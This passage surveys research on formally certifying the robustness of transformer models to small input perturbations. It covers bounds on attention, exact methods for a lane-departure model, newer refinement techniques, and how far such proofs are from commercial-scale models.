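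When two words could change at once, the average certified ℓ2 radius on SST fell to 0.229, 0.149 and 0.083 for the three depths. The sentences in this test had at most 16 words, compared with 32 in the single-word test, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. The two-word test has no upper bound because there were too many word pairs to search.

A small certified radius could reflect either a sensitive model or an imprecise proof. An experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that the radii at least partly reflect the model. They took the words with the smallest and largest certified radii in each of 100 SST sentences, after adjusting for the length of each word's embedding, and looked up how strongly people had rated their sentiment, from 0 for neutral to 2 for very positive or very negative. The words with the smallest radii averaged 0.57, and those with the largest averaged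 0.01. When words were chosen by the size of the gradient instead, the averages were much closer, at 0.47 and 0.40. The experiment used a one-layer model, for which the proofs are most precise.

Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation in the transformers they verified, because it loosens the bounds. Accuracy stayed about the same, and most later studies made the same change. The proofs hold for the modified networks, not for a standard transformer with the same training.

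### Larger radii and whole sets of synonyms

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, replaced the planes with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If two attention weights depend on the same unknown with opposite signs, adding the weights cancels that unknown, as should happen in the two-token example. Bonaert and colleagues also used the fact that the softmax weights add up to 1.

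They report average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. The ℓ2 results for models like those in the table can't have improved that much. Multiplying the three-layer radius of 0.173 by 28 gives 4.8, but a valid certified radius can't exceed 0.59, the distance to a word that flips the label. The gain must come from cases where the earlier method gave very small radii, such as deeper models or other norms.

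Bonaert and colleagues also studied a more realistic threat, in which an attacker can replace every word in a long sentence with any of its synonyms, rather than move one embedding within a ball. One proof can cover every version of the sentence if the region it describes contains the embeddings of all the synonyms. They verified a high share of such sentences, in cases where testing each version would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as the proof.

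Replacing words with synonyms is only one kind of edit. Inserting or deleting words changes the number of tokens, and swapping two words changes their order. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that proofs about embeddings don't cover insertions, deletions or swaps. An earlier verifier called ARC could handle them, but only in recurrent networks.

In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) returned to linear bounds but treated the softmax as a single function of all its scores. Because an attention weight always rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises, they could choose the slope for each score separately. A direct extension of the usual method would have to consider up to 3ⁿ cases for n words, or about 10¹⁵ for a 32-word sentence, whereas theirs needs at most 2n. On SST and Yelp, their certified radii were up to 3.24 times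 as large as those of Shi and colleagues, with similar running times. They also proved robustness when three or more words changed at once.

### Exact answers for a driving model

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, wanted the true distance to the nearest error instead of a lower bound. Their method can't represent the exponentials in softmax exactly, so they trained transformers with sparsemax, which also produces weights that add up to 1 but consists of linear pieces. For two scores, the first weight is

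½(1 + s₁ − s₂), cut off at 0 and 1

Scores of 1 and 0 therefore give weights of 1 and 0, compared with 0.73 and 0.27 under softmax. The remaining problem contains only linear pieces and products, so a commercial optimisation program can solve it exactly if the network is small enough.

The task was to warn that a car is about to leave its lane. The model's input was ten time steps of driving data, each with 14 measurements such as speed and distance from the lane's centre, and it predicted a departure to the left, to the right or not at all. It had one layer with two attention heads of four dimensions each. Liao and colleagues let the perturbation change only the last time step and measured its size as the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). Even so, the problem had about 2,500 binary variables. Solving it took an average of 223 seconds on five test inputs, compared with 2,367 seconds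 without the researchers' two shortcuts.

Five transformers and five fully connected networks of similar size were trained, and each was tested on 20 inputs. The fully connected networks were provably robust to an ℓ1 change of 0.01 in all 100 tests, while the transformers were robust in 69. In the other 31, the average robustness value was 0.0041. The method is exact, so an imprecise proof can't explain these failures. The transformers were slightly more accurate on unaltered data.

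In a separate comparison of one transformer with one fully connected network, the transformer was more robust on 26 of 60 inputs, less robust on 32 and equally robust on two, so some of the difference in the larger test may come from the particular training runs. The networks are also tiny. A proof about sparsemax attention doesn't hold for the softmax version, even though the two were about equally accurate in these tests.

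### Choosing between two planes

The plane below a product touches it at some corners of the allowed range and lies far below it at the opposite one. A second plane does the reverse. If q and k lie between −1 and 1, the two lower planes are

A = −q − k − 1 and B = q + k − 1

Using whichever is higher at each point would give a better bound, but the result has a crease and is no longer linear. Keeping both planes for every product would make their number grow exponentially from layer to layer. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way around this by writing the higher of the two as

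A + ReLU(B − A)

Verifiers for earlier networks already had good linear bounds for ReLU. Replacing ReLU(B − A) with α(B − A) gives a blend of the two planes:

(1 − α)A + αB

With α = 0, the blend is the plane Shi and colleagues used. In this example, the blend with α = ½ is flat at −1 and never lies more than 2 below the product, whereas A can lie 4 below it. The best α depends on how later layers use the product. One version of the method picks A or B by a simple rule. The other adjusts every α with a gradient-based optimiser, much as training adjusts weights, until the lower bound on the margin becomes positive.

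Liu and colleagues tested ten models that label SST and Yelp sentences. Eight had one, two, three or six layers, with eight heads and 512 numbers per token. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a small model derived from BERT, with four layers and 12 heads. Each of the 1,400 tests perturbed one word's embedding, with the size of the perturbation measured in the ℓ1 norm. The table gives the average time in seconds per SST test on two graphics processors.

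| Model | Method of Shi and colleagues | Simple rule | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.7 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

On one-layer models, all three methods certified similar radii. On six-layer models, the simple rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the older method did, and the optimised version up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, the radii were up to about 2.7 times as large. The simple rule sometimes did worse than the older method. The optimised version did worse in only one test, but it took 11 to 16 minutes per sentence on six-layer models.

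Liu and colleagues didn't search for label-changing words, so their results don't show how much of the gap remains. The earlier Yelp results suggest it is still large. In Shi and colleagues' three-layer model, the average certified ℓ1 radius was 2% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word. A 3.6-fold improvement would raise that to 7%.

### When the proof fails

If a verifier's lower bound on the margin is negative, the result is inconclusive, because there may be an adversarial example within the budget or the bound may just be too low. An attack can settle the question by finding an adversarial example, and an exact method can settle it either way. Another verifier may also prove robustness where the first one failed.

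In a Yelp example from Liu and colleagues, the older method produced a negative bound for one sentence. For the same model, sentence and budget, their optimiser also started with a negative bound but raised it above zero after about 800 steps, showing that the label had been safe all along. The older method's negative result therefore reflected a weakness in the proof rather than in the model.

Inconclusive results also mean that robust accuracy is known only as a range. If a verifier proves 60 out of 100 inputs robust and an attack fools the model on 10 of the others, the remaining 30 are undecided, so robust accuracy lies between 60% and 90%.

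The same caution applies to comparisons between architectures. A verifier may certify smaller radii for a transformer than for a convolutional network only because attention is harder to bound. Liao and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison by computing the true distances, but nobody has done the same for an ImageNet transformer.

### Single heads of GPT-2

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, tried to measure how much precision attention verifiers lose, noting that a weak certificate "cannot be told apart from a fragile model." The study separately analysed each of the 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The perturbation changed the normalised token vectors that a head takes as input, and the property to be verified was a limit on how far the head's output could move in a chosen direction, such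 as one that favours one next word over another.

The exact problem is hard because it involves the product of two uncertain quantities. Ataei proved that the softmax isn't the cause. If the query stays fixed and only the other tokens change, a program can find the exact worst case quickly. If the query can change too, and each token's entries have their own ranges, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. But the exact worst case for a single head is again easy to compute if each token can only change to one of a short list of alternatives, which is an important case for text.

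For the general problem, Ataei's method handles the products together. It adds a table of variables for the products of all pairs of uncertain quantities, with conditions that keep the table consistent. This keeps the weights linked to the values they multiply. Bounding the operations separately adds up their worst errors, even though there may be no single perturbation that causes them all.

In the fixed-query cases, the new bound could be compared with the exact worst case. Halving the perturbation size cut the gap between them to about a quarter, as the theory predicts. The change in the head's output fell only to about half, so the gap shrinks relative to that change as perturbations get smaller. On every head, the new bound was tighter than those from CROWN and an optimised version of CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

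These results cover only parts of a model. A bound on one head doesn't show that GPT-2's prediction stays the same, because the perturbation also passes through the other heads, the feed-forward steps and the later layers. A verifier would have to combine bounds for all of these parts, and the earlier methods lose much of their precision in doing so.

### How far proofs are from commercial models

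The six-layer classifiers and TinyBERT are the largest complete transformers in these results. Judging by its dimensions, the six-layer model has about 9 million weights, excluding word embeddings. ViT-Base, a modest image model, has 86 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion in 96 layers, almost 20,000 times as many as the six-layer model. Companies have mostly stopped publishing the sizes of their newer models.

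Loss of precision is probably a bigger obstacle than running time. Shi and colleagues' method took 9 to 11 times as long on six layers as on three, but still only about ten seconds. Its certified ℓ2 radius for Yelp, however, fell by half from two layers to three. If the radius kept halving with each layer, it would be about 500 times smaller for a 12-layer model than for a three-layer one. Better bounds would slow this decline, but they would have to slow it a great deal to certify a useful radius for a deep model.

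Randomised smoothing and LipShiFT don't close this gap, because neither guarantees the output of an ordinary transformer. Randomised smoothing's guarantee applies to a vote over noisy copies of the input, and LipShiFT's applies to a specially designed architecture.

The inputs in these proofs are also much simpler than those a commercial product receives. Most of the proofs cover one short sentence in which one word changes, and each new sentence needs a new proof. By contrast, an attacker who alters a photograph changes every patch, and the prompt around it may contain thousands of tokens.

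Verifying a commercial model would also require a new definition of the property to be proved. A review classifier has two labels, so a proof only needs to show that the margin stays positive. A commercial model writes its answer one token at a time, and a question about a photograph may have many correct answers. It would be possible in principle to prove that the first token stays the same, but a harmless change of wording could violate this property, and an answer that satisfies it could still describe the wrong scene.
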